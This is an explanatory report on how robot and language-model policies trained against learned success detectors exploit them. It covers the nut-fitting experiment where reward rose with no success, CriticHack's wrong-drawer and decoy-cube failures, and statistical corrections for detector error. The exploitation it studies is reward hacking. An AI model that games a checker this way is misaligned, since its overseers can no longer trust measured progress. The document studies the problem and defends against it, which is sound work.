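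But Zhou and colleagues compared two separate models, neither trained on the verifier's verdicts, so the fall from 68% to 17% doesn't show how one policy's errors change during training. Both effects could occur together in a policy trained on a detector's verdicts. Its remaining failures would become subtler as it improved, and training would reinforce the failures that the detector accepts.

Gupta and Joshi found some evidence from training itself. In one study, a weak language-model judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. In another, the majority vote of a model's own answers was used as the correct answer. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, although in this case the source of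 the verdicts was changing along with the policy. In a third study, incomplete program tests inflated the reward during training, but the false positives did not grow over 800 steps and accuracy on other problems was unaffected. Presumably the model did not learn a reliable way to write programs with the particular errors those tests missed.

For verifiers that compare an answer with a known reference, Gupta and Joshi still regard it as a hypothesis that accuracy worsens during training. Accuracy measured before training is a rough guide to whether a detector will improve a policy. In one study, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, and judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. But another verifier that was far more accurate than a standard checker on a fixed set of answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The evidence is also narrow, because 44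 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

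## What happens when robot policies are trained against a detector?

Robot policies were exploiting learned detectors years before the language-model experiments. At first, researchers reported only whether the trained policy could do its task, not how often the detector was wrong during training. Experiments from 2026 recorded true outcomes alongside the detector's scores. False positives multiplied in a policy that never succeeded, and in another policy one kind of failure became more common while the success rate rose.

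### Retraining the detector

The early detectors were small image classifiers that developers trained once and then froze. Singh and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm can take the robot into states unlike any in the classifier's training set, where the classifier may wrongly output "success". Preventing that in advance would require negative examples from every part of the state space the robot could reach.

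Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, used the policy to find the missing examples. Their method, VICE, starts with examples of the finished task, then repeatedly runs the policy, retrains the classifier to tell those examples from the states the policy has just visited, and trains the policy on the new classifier. A state wrongly classified as finished in one round becomes a negative example in the next.

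"Variational Inverse Control with Events" compares VICE with a fixed classifier, whose negatives came from a random policy, on three simulated tasks. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version of each method trained to succeed at least once during the episode. Lower is better.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
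| Moving a point through a maze | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a spot | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so the policy trained on the fixed classifier ended up further away than it began. VICE also beat the true success signal on two of the tasks. That signal was 1 near the goal and 0 everywhere else, so it gives a policy no guidance until the policy first succeeds, while a classifier's score can rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal. Some of VICE's advantage may therefore come from better guidance rather than fewer false positives.

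VICE needed many examples, including 10,000 for the pushing task. Singh and colleagues started with 80 images per task on a real robot and asked a person for more labels during training. At regular intervals, their system picked the state with the highest score since the last query, and the person said whether it was a success. Success rates over ten trials were as follows.

| Task | Label queries | Fixed classifier | VICE alone | Queries alone | VICE with queries |
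|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The row of zeros for the fixed classifier looks like exploitation, but neither team measured the classifier's false-positive rate during training. Policies can also fail without exploiting a classifier. In Singh and colleagues' simulated door and ball-picking tasks, most policies trained on the true success signal failed too.

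Both remedies also change the test that a developer would want to evaluate. VICE produces a new classifier every round, so any sensitivity and specificity measured before training belong to a model that is no longer in use. Its labels also get worse as the policy improves, because VICE counts every state the policy visits as a negative, including real successes. Suppose the policy's successes look just like the finished examples, the classifier trains on equal numbers of examples and policy states, and a share $\pi$ of the policy's states are successes. The best possible classifier then gives a success the score

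$$\frac{1}{1+\pi}$$

which is 1 for a policy that never succeeds and 0.5 for one that always does. At the fixed threshold of 0.85 that Johannsmeier and Narang used, such a classifier would reject every true success once $\pi$ passed 18%. Training can carry on, because VICE uses the scores and not a thresholded verdict, and successes still score above failures. But the classifier no longer has error rates that mean the same thing from one round to the next.

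The label queries have a different problem, which is that they suit training better than measurement. Singh and colleagues found that querying the highest-scoring states worked better than querying the states the classifier was least sure of, since only a high-scoring state can be a harmful false positive. But this leaves every low-scoring state unchecked, so the labels can't show how many successes the classifier misses. The error rate among the highest-scoring states may also be quite different from the rate among all accepted states. Each label then becomes training data for the classifier, so it can't serve as an independent test of the updated version.

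### Rising reward with no success at all

General vision-language models removed the need to train a classifier for each task, but policies can still exploit them. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) asked such a model whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, and used the yes-or-no answer as the only reward. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

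This is unusually clear evidence that a detector's error rate changed. When true success is zero, every positive verdict is false, so the average predicted reward equals the false-positive rate. The model and its instruction stayed the same throughout, so the rise in predicted reward shows that specificity fell because the policy changed.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins. It takes a few successful demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks, and cuts each one off at every possible point, which yields many clips of an unfinished task and a few of a finished one. A second model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the detector's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the proposal if it raises

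$$\text{Sp} + 0.01\,\text{Se}$$

on the clips, and tries 100 proposals in each search. The weighting makes one point of specificity worth a hundred points of sensitivity. An instruction that makes the model reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers after finding one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

For a task in which the robot moves a can, the new instruction changed the error rates on the demonstration clips like this.

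| | Original instruction | Optimized instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 68.8% |
| Specificity | 73.9% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The policy trained with the optimized detector clearly did better, even though that detector is slightly worse by Youden's J and should have taught the policy a little more slowly if its errors were random. This fits the view that false positives a policy can learn to produce do more harm than false negatives. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, the optimized instruction gave a success rate about 20% higher than the original after some 100 episodes, and roughly matched a hand-defined success criterion.

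The zero false-positive rate deserves less weight than these policy results. Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same clips they used to choose the instruction, and every negative clip was the beginning of a successful attempt. None showed a dropped can or a near-miss. Some of the chosen instructions, such as one that describes a blue stick as red, also match the model's visual errors, so they may stop working if the lighting or camera changes.

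### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues studied a failure in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object, which a developer could miss more easily than a policy that never succeeds.

Liang and colleagues had already seen this on a real robot. They trained one policy with their own detector, *Robometer*, and another with the 4B version of *RoboReward*. Both started at 20% success and trained for up to 45 minutes. The *Robometer* policy reached 85% and the *RoboReward* policy 55%, because *RoboReward* often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues had trained *Robometer* to give zero progress to videos of a task other than the one in the instruction. *CriticHack* examines whether this training was enough.

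In the first task, a simulated robot must open the middle of three drawers by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if it fails and the robot pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres. Luo and colleagues trained the same initial policy on several rewards, each for 40 rounds of 126 episodes. The control reward, "completion", was the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each trained policy then made 512 attempts. Luo and colleagues took the outcomes from the simulator, which the detectors had no access to.

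The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following amounts, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 (±3.4) | +10.9 (±3.6) |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 (±4.7) | +11.6 (±3.8) |
| Completion (control) | 5 | +13.9 (±4.4) | +1.6 (±3.6) |

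Wrong-object failures rose in all five *Robometer* runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. The control shows that the task, the robot and the learning algorithm don't cause this increase on their own. Greater distance from the initial policy doesn't explain it either, because both groups ended about equally far from that policy. Three more runs per reward on a second machine gave a similar result.

A developer would not see these failures in the rising success rate. In a parallel set of runs from a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each attempt before and after training. Across five runs, of the failures in which the robot had achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that would have failed anyway.

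Luo and colleagues then ran policies from the simulator on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to the same dimensions. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. These trials show that the tendency toward these failures carries over from simulator to hardware. Because the robot did no learning during the trials, they don't show what would happen if a policy were trained on a real robot's camera images.

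### How a good AUROC hid the problem

Before training, *Robometer* was barely better than chance at telling successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539 on the initial policy's 512 attempts. It still looked like a sound choice because its AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850.

Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures, then

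$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

The initial policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against the wrong-object failures and 0.914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. The overall figure is high because the other failures made up five-sixths of all failures, and *Robometer* rejected them easily, since in most of them the robot hardly did anything. The test for carcinoembryonic antigen looked good in comparisons with healthy people for the same reason.

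To find out why *Robometer* made this mistake, Luo and colleagues scored the same recordings again with different instructions. An instruction to pick up a cup brought nearly every score close to zero, so *Robometer* does respond to the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, *Robometer* still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It apparently recognises drawer-opening but does not distinguish which drawer the instruction means. The videos with mismatched instructions that Liang and colleagues used for training would not necessarily teach that distinction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

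### Which failures grow

The reweighting formula from the language-model discussion predicts which outcomes will become more common. For a kind of outcome $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the growth rate at the start of training is

$$\frac{d\,\ln p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = E[r\,|\,c] - E[r]$$

where $E[r\,|\,c]$ is the average reward for that kind and $E[r]$ is the average over all the initial policy's episodes. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all episodes 0.32. The two growth rates are therefore 0.32 and 0.29, almost the same. Wrong-object failures don't need to outscore successes in order to multiply, only to outscore the many attempts that go nowhere.

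The formula also suggests that the problem mainly affects weak policies, which most need training. With the same scores, a policy that already succeeded about 90% of the time would have an average reward of roughly 0.61, and wrong-object failures would no longer stand out.

The comparison with the overall average is valid only if a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other kind of episode. This isn't true of the second task, in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube sits nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, the robot tended to go to the same place and stack the other cube. Stacking the decoy therefore competes with stacking the target, and the rule compares the scores of those two outcomes.

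*Robometer* gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. So if the target is in the first position and a nearly red decoy is in the second, the policy should learn to stack the decoy. If the cubes are swapped, it should learn to stack the target. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. *Robometer* scored stacks of the blue cube very low, so stacking the target should earn a higher score on average.

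Luo and colleagues made all three predictions before training, and all three were correct. In the first arrangement, training on *Robometer* raised decoy stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%, whereas training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them. In the other two, training on *Robometer* cut decoy stacks from 18% to zero and raised true success to 88% and 84%. Whether *Robometer* was a harmful or an excellent reward for this task therefore depended on where the cubes stood.

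### A check before training

A developer can use the rule to check a detector with only the initial policy. The developer records one batch of episodes, between 120 and 512 in these experiments, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the candidate detector. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they compete with, training should make these failures more common. One batch is small enough to label by hand, whereas a single training run produced 5,040 episodes.

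Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. The comparison score in the table is the average over all episodes for the drawer task and over target stacks for stacking.

| Study | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Predicted growth | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% to 26% |
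| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, different starting policy* | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% to 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% to 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% to 0% |
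| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% to 0% |

\* Prediction made after training.

All nine predictions were right, but they are not independent. They all come from one team and two tasks, eight use some form of *Robometer*, and the same result for *RoboReward-8B* was easy to predict once the first drawer result was known. The stacking arrangements are the most convincing because the rule correctly predicted opposite results for the same detector.

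They also show that the check needs judgement. If Luo and colleagues had compared decoy stacks with the average over all episodes, as they did for the drawer, they would have wrongly predicted growth in the second and third stacking arrangements. Whoever runs the check has to work out which behaviours the policy will trade off against each other. They also have to think of the failure in advance, because the check covers only kinds of failure that the labels distinguish and that the initial policy already produces.

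The rule predicts the direction of change better than its size. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial drawer episodes to match the reward gain that *Robometer* training achieved, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For a classifier trained on simulator labels, the rule predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the actual gain was 16 points.

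The formula worked better in a more restricted setup, where the policy was frozen and training changed only how often it started from each of 24 fixed patterns of random noise. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. Some of these runs also overoptimized the reward. Out of 64 attempts in each of two drawer runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

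### Removing the evidence

If *Robometer* rewards the robot for moving the wrong object, one fix is to hide that movement. After each episode, Luo and colleagues loaded the saved simulator states, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and re-rendered the camera images. *Robometer* then scored the new images, in which an attempt that opened only the upper drawer looked like one that opened nothing.

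This re-rendered reward removed the effect on both tasks. On the drawer, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, similar to the changes with the completion control. In the stacking arrangement where *Robometer* had done the most damage, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the Franka arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with plain *Robometer*, and succeeded about as often.

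Two controls help explain why it worked. Redrawing the images without moving anything back left the problem in place, so the redrawing was not what helped. Giving no reward whenever another object moved more than a millimetre was far too strict for the drawer task, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

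The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that tracks the position of every object. A developer with such a simulator could often write a success rule instead of using the detector, as in the completion control. Re-rendering is most useful when there are too many tasks to write a rule for each one. It can't be used when a robot learns in the real world, because there is no simulator to re-render the video with the drawer put back.

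### Did the detector's error rates move?

The *CriticHack* results provide much more direct evidence of a change in the policy's failures than of a change in the detector's error rates. Wrong-object failures rose from 17% to 34% of all failures under *Robometer* training. If the AUROC for each kind of failure stayed the same, that shift would lower the overall AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.79. There is some evidence that these AUROCs did stay roughly the same. With the other starting policy, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.365 before training and 0.401 afterwards.

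On 4,464 drawer episodes from the restricted setup, the detector accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures at a threshold of 0.6. Applying those rates to the mix of failures before and after the main *Robometer* runs gives a specificity of about 83% before and 68% after. These are rough estimates because the acceptance rates come from different policies, but they show how a frozen detector can lose 15 points of specificity through a spectrum effect alone.

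*Robometer*'s average score rose by 0.137 during training. The change in the mix of outcomes accounts for about 0.09 of that, so scores must also have risen within at least one kind of outcome. Under the completion control, the change in mix accounts for the whole rise. This difference suggests that the policy also learned to raise its *Robometer* score without changing the outcome, but the unexplained part of the rise could have come from successes as easily as from failures. The nut-fitting experiment is therefore still the only one of these that directly shows a frozen detector's false-positive rate rising.

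### How far the results generalize

Both *CriticHack* tasks placed a plausible wrong object beside the right one, and both started with policies that usually failed. Many real workspaces are cluttered, but many failures do not involve choosing the wrong object. The same rule might apply to a part that stops just short of its socket, since that attempt would probably score above one that never reached the socket, but Luo and colleagues did not test such near-misses. Not every policy trained on *Robometer* learns to move the wrong object. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on a real robot, the policy learned to stop doing so.

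No other laboratory appears to have repeated the *CriticHack* experiments yet. The closest follow-up, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), cites them and reports that as a policy improves, its failures can become fewer but harder for a fixed visual judge to detect. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when language models checked the answers of stronger models.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the growth rule. Under the reweighting formula, training should preserve a language model's original odds between a correct answer and a wrong one that earns the same reward. In practice, training can change those odds because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. In the paper's experiments, exploitation increased with a shortcut's "universality", roughly the range of prompts on which it works, and this effect vanished when each prompt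 had its own copy of the model. The *CriticHack* policies each learned a single task. A robot policy that learns many tasks at once could learn a shortcut on one and use it on others, which a check of one task's initial episodes would not predict.

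## What counts as the truth when a detector is tested?

Every sensitivity and specificity so far came from comparing a detector's verdicts with what researchers took as the truth: simulator state, an answer key, or the judgment of someone who watched the video. Faults in this reference standard distort the measured accuracy even when the test episodes are well chosen. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) sorts these faults for emergency physicians and explains which way each one pushes the results, and the directions are the same for success detectors.

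| Bias | How it arises with a detector | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect reference, unrelated errors | Labellers make random slips | Too low | Too low |
| Imperfect reference, shared errors | The same camera view fools the labeller and the detector | Usually too high | Usually too high |
| Partial verification | The developer labels mostly accepted episodes and leaves out the rest | Too high | Too low |
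| Differential verification | Accepted and rejected episodes get different checks | Either | Either |
| Incorporation | The detector's verdict helps to define the label | Too high | Too high |
| Unblinded review | The labeller sees the verdict before deciding | Too high | Too high |

### Labels with errors of their own

An imperfect reference standard can make a test look better than it is, as happens with whooping cough. The traditional standard, bacterial culture, rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 patients with coughing fits, in which researchers combined culture, antibody tests and a test for the bacterium's DNA, and concluded that 27 patients were infected. Culture had found 8 of them and the DNA test 10, so the DNA test's sensitivity was 37%. Measured against culture alone, it would have been 62.5%, because the DNA test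 detected 5 of the 8 culture-positive patients. The figure is higher because infections that are easy to culture are also easier to detect by DNA. The other five infected patients the DNA test found would have counted as false positives, making its specificity look slightly too low.

The invented detector from the first two-by-two table shows how much measured sensitivity and specificity depend on which cases are mislabelled. Its true sensitivity is 90% and its true specificity is 95%, and it is tested on 200 successes and 800 failures. Suppose labellers get 5% of each group wrong, or 50 labels in total.

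| Where the 50 wrong labels fall | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| At random | 75.2% | 93.9% |
| On episodes that the detector also got wrong | 95.7% | 100% |

Random labelling slips lower measured sensitivity by 15 points because failures are so common. Labellers mark 40 failures as successes, the detector correctly rejects 38 of them, and each of those rejections counts as a missed success. In the last row, the detector's 40 false acceptances count as correct because the labellers made the same mistake.

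Kohn and colleagues consider shared errors the more common case in medicine, and this is probably true for detectors too. A labeller who watches the same video as the detector has the same blocked view of the gripper. If a connector looks fully seated but hasn't latched, both are likely to call it a success. Labels made by someone who could inspect the scene or tug on the connector would not share that weakness.

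References are also often wrong where answers seem easy to check. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on steps of mathematical solutions. A stricter reference isn't always better. The original tests for MBPP, another programming benchmark, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended set of tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

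Using the simulator's state avoids errors of perception but still requires a rule for which positions count as success. In the drawer experiment, an opening of 54 millimetres counted as a success and one of 53 did not. Gupta and Joshi note a similar limit in computer-checked mathematics, where the checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

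### Labelling mostly the acceptances

Labeling takes time, and false acceptances do the most damage in training, so a developer has good reason to label mostly accepted episodes. Singh and colleagues did something like this when they asked a person about the highest-scoring states. But a study of the detector's accuracy will be poor if the developer then ignores the unlabeled episodes.

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme medical example, a study of 1,366 children who had their appendix removed. Lower-right abdominal pain had a sensitivity of 96% for appendicitis and a specificity of only 5%. Surgeons rarely operate on a child without that pain, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither the pain nor the disease. The results therefore reflect how surgeons choose patients more than how useful the symptom is.

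Suppose a detector accepts 300 of 1,000 episodes. The developer labels all 300, but only a random 70 of the 700 rejected ones.

| Verdict | Episodes | Labelled | Successes among labelled | Failures among labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Rejected | 700 | 70 | 7 | 63 |

If we count only the labelled episodes, sensitivity is 270 / 277 = 97.5% and specificity is 63 / 93 = 67.7%. Both figures are wrong because the labelled set contains every episode the detector accepted but only a tenth of those it rejected.

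Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Choosing episodes by verdict distorts sensitivity and specificity, but not the share of successes within each verdict. Of the labelled rejections, 10% were successes, so the 700 rejections should contain about 70 successes and 630 failures. Adding the accepted episodes gives 340 successes and 660 failures. The corrected sensitivity is 270 / 340 = 79.4%, and the corrected specificity is 630 / 660 = 95.5%. In general, with $A$ for the share of episodes accepted, $V$ for the share of labelled acceptances that succeeded, and $U$ for the share of labelled rejections that succeeded,

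$$\text{Se} = \frac{AV}{AV + (1-A)U} \qquad\qquad \text{Sp} = \frac{(1-A)(1-U)}{(1-A)(1-U) + A(1-V)}$$

The detector misses a fifth of successes and accepts fewer than one failure in twenty, but without the correction it appears to miss almost no successes and accept a third of failures. The correction also lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% in real data from a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*.

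The method assumes that, among episodes with the same verdict, the choice of which to label is unrelated to the true outcome. Suppose the developer had labelled the 70 highest-scoring rejections instead of a random 70, and half of them were successes. The formula would then count half of all 700 rejections as successes and put sensitivity at 44%. If the choice depends only on the score, the developer can fix this by applying the correction separately within bands of scores, provided that every band contains some labels.

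Even a valid correction can be very imprecise, as Cronin and Vickers (2008) showed in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. They simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10% against the reference standard, mostly those with high test results. The test's true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of about 100 people, all of them checked, would have been equally precise. The estimates were unstable because they depended on very few missed cases, often one or none.

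In the detector example, each labelled rejection represents ten episodes, so finding eight successes instead of seven among the 70 labelled rejections would lower the corrected sensitivity to 77.1%. Sampling error in those 70 labels alone gives a sensitivity range of roughly 67% to 89%. Specificity stays between about 95.0% and 95.7% over the same range, because it depends mainly on the 30 false acceptances, and the developer labelled every acceptance. Labelling mostly acceptances is therefore a reasonable way to measure specificity when failures are common, as long as the developer applies the correction and doesn't expect a precise sensitivity.

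### Different checks for different verdicts

Some researchers check everyone, but use a different reference standard depending on the test result. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that tested for fractures by whether adults with an injured elbow could fully straighten it. All 647 patients who couldn't had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, 58 had an X-ray, which found two fractures. The researchers followed up the other 253 for later problems and found three more fractures. If fractures were as common in those 253 as in the 58, X-rays would have found about six more, and the test would have missed about 11 fractures instead of 5.

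A small fracture that heals unnoticed makes the test look right whatever its result. If the patient can't straighten the elbow, an X-ray shows the fracture and the result counts as a true positive. If the patient can, no problem appears later and the result counts as a true negative. Such patients raise both sensitivity and specificity. A disease that can't be detected on the day of the test but shows up during follow-up makes the test look wrong either way.

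For a detector, the direction of the bias depends on which check is more likely to result in a success label. Suppose a developer inspects accepted episodes at the robot but only glances at the video of rejected ones. A peg that is fully inserted but hidden behind the gripper then counts as a success if the detector accepted the episode and as a failure if it didn't, so the detector is scored as right either way. A connector that looks seated but hasn't latched counts as a failure on inspection and a success on video, so the detector is scored as wrong either way. If the test includes both kinds of episode, the errors may partly cancel, but the developer can't tell by how much. The developer can avoid the problem by inspecting a random sample of the rejected episodes at the robot too.

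### Verdicts that influence the labels

Incorporation bias occurs when the test result is part of the definition of the disease. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of how well a blood protein, troponin T, predicted major cardiac events. These events included heart attacks, which the researchers defined by a raised level of troponin T. A developer introduces the same bias by taking the majority vote of several models as the truth when the detector under test is one of those models.

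Unblinded review is a milder form of the same circularity. In a study of acute heart failure, two cardiologists diagnosed each patient without seeing the result of the blood test under investigation, but they did see the chest X-ray. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues point out that this finding shows only how heavily the cardiologists relied on the X-ray. A labelling tool that displays the detector's score next to the video can cause the same problem, since a person who is unsure may go along with the score.

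Rechecking labels can bias a detector's measured accuracy if the developer reviews only the episodes on which the detector and the labeller disagreed. Each labelling mistake corrected in those episodes raises the measured accuracy, but the review misses the mistakes that both made, and correcting those would lower it. A fair review would also include a random sample of the episodes on which they agreed.

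A biased study can still be useful if we know the direction of the bias. Kohn and colleagues mention a study of plain X-rays for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons who made the final diagnosis had seen the X-rays, which should have inflated sensitivity, yet sensitivity was still too low to rule out a blockage. Similarly, a detector that performs poorly against labels made using its own output would almost certainly perform worse against independent labels.

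### Correcting the success rate

Developers often want to know the policy's true success rate more than the detector's accuracy. The share of episodes the detector accepts is a biased estimate of it. The equation for the average reward, introduced with random errors, also gives the apparent success rate $A$:

$$A = (1-\text{Sp}) + J\pi$$

Solving for the true success rate $\pi$ gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease surveys:

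$$\hat\pi = \frac{A - (1-\text{Sp})}{J} = \frac{A + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

The formula subtracts the acceptance rate that would occur if every episode failed, then divides the result by the difference between the detector's acceptance rates on successful and failed episodes. If a detector accepts 60% of episodes, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 94%, the estimated success rate is 0.54 / 0.84 = 64%. If specificity has fallen to 70%, as it can when a policy trains on the detector, the estimate is 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

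A developer who measured specificity only before training would therefore overstate the final success rate by 14 points. The developer could also mistake a decline for progress. Suppose the detector accepted 50% of episodes early in training, when its specificity was still 94%. The true success rate at that point was 52%. By the end of training, the acceptance rate had risen to 60%, but the true success rate had fallen to 50%.

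Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data can't rule out zero. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people in a separate study. The formula can also return impossible values. If the detector above, with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity, accepted 95% of episodes, the estimate would be 106%. Over many episodes, such a result means that the error rates no longer apply, because a detector with those rates would accept at most 90%. Edwards and colleagues think the biggest obstacle to using the method is the lack of error rates that carry over to the main study.

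Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. (They are a different team from the one behind RoboReward.) A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it above that, so it makes weak and strong models look more alike. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval based on the variance

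$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{A(1-A)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people have labelled. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. Dividing by $J^2$ makes the whole expression large for a weak judge.

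They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But none of the seven judges they compared on this task was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat an average of the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% of each to be worth using this way, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right.

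The estimator is also undefined when the detector returns the same verdict every time, because J is then zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check on a food-ordering agent that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The grading model's written comments often mentioned the defects, but its scores were not connected to the pass-or-fail decision.

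### Sharing one calibration between two models

The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays valid when the success rate differs between the labelled answers and the new ones, as Lee and colleagues emphasise, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Error rates measured on one model's answers can therefore be reused for another model only if the judge has the same error rates on that model's answers.

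In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this shortcut on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key served as the truth, and by that standard Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on biology. The estimates below show Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

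| Method | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
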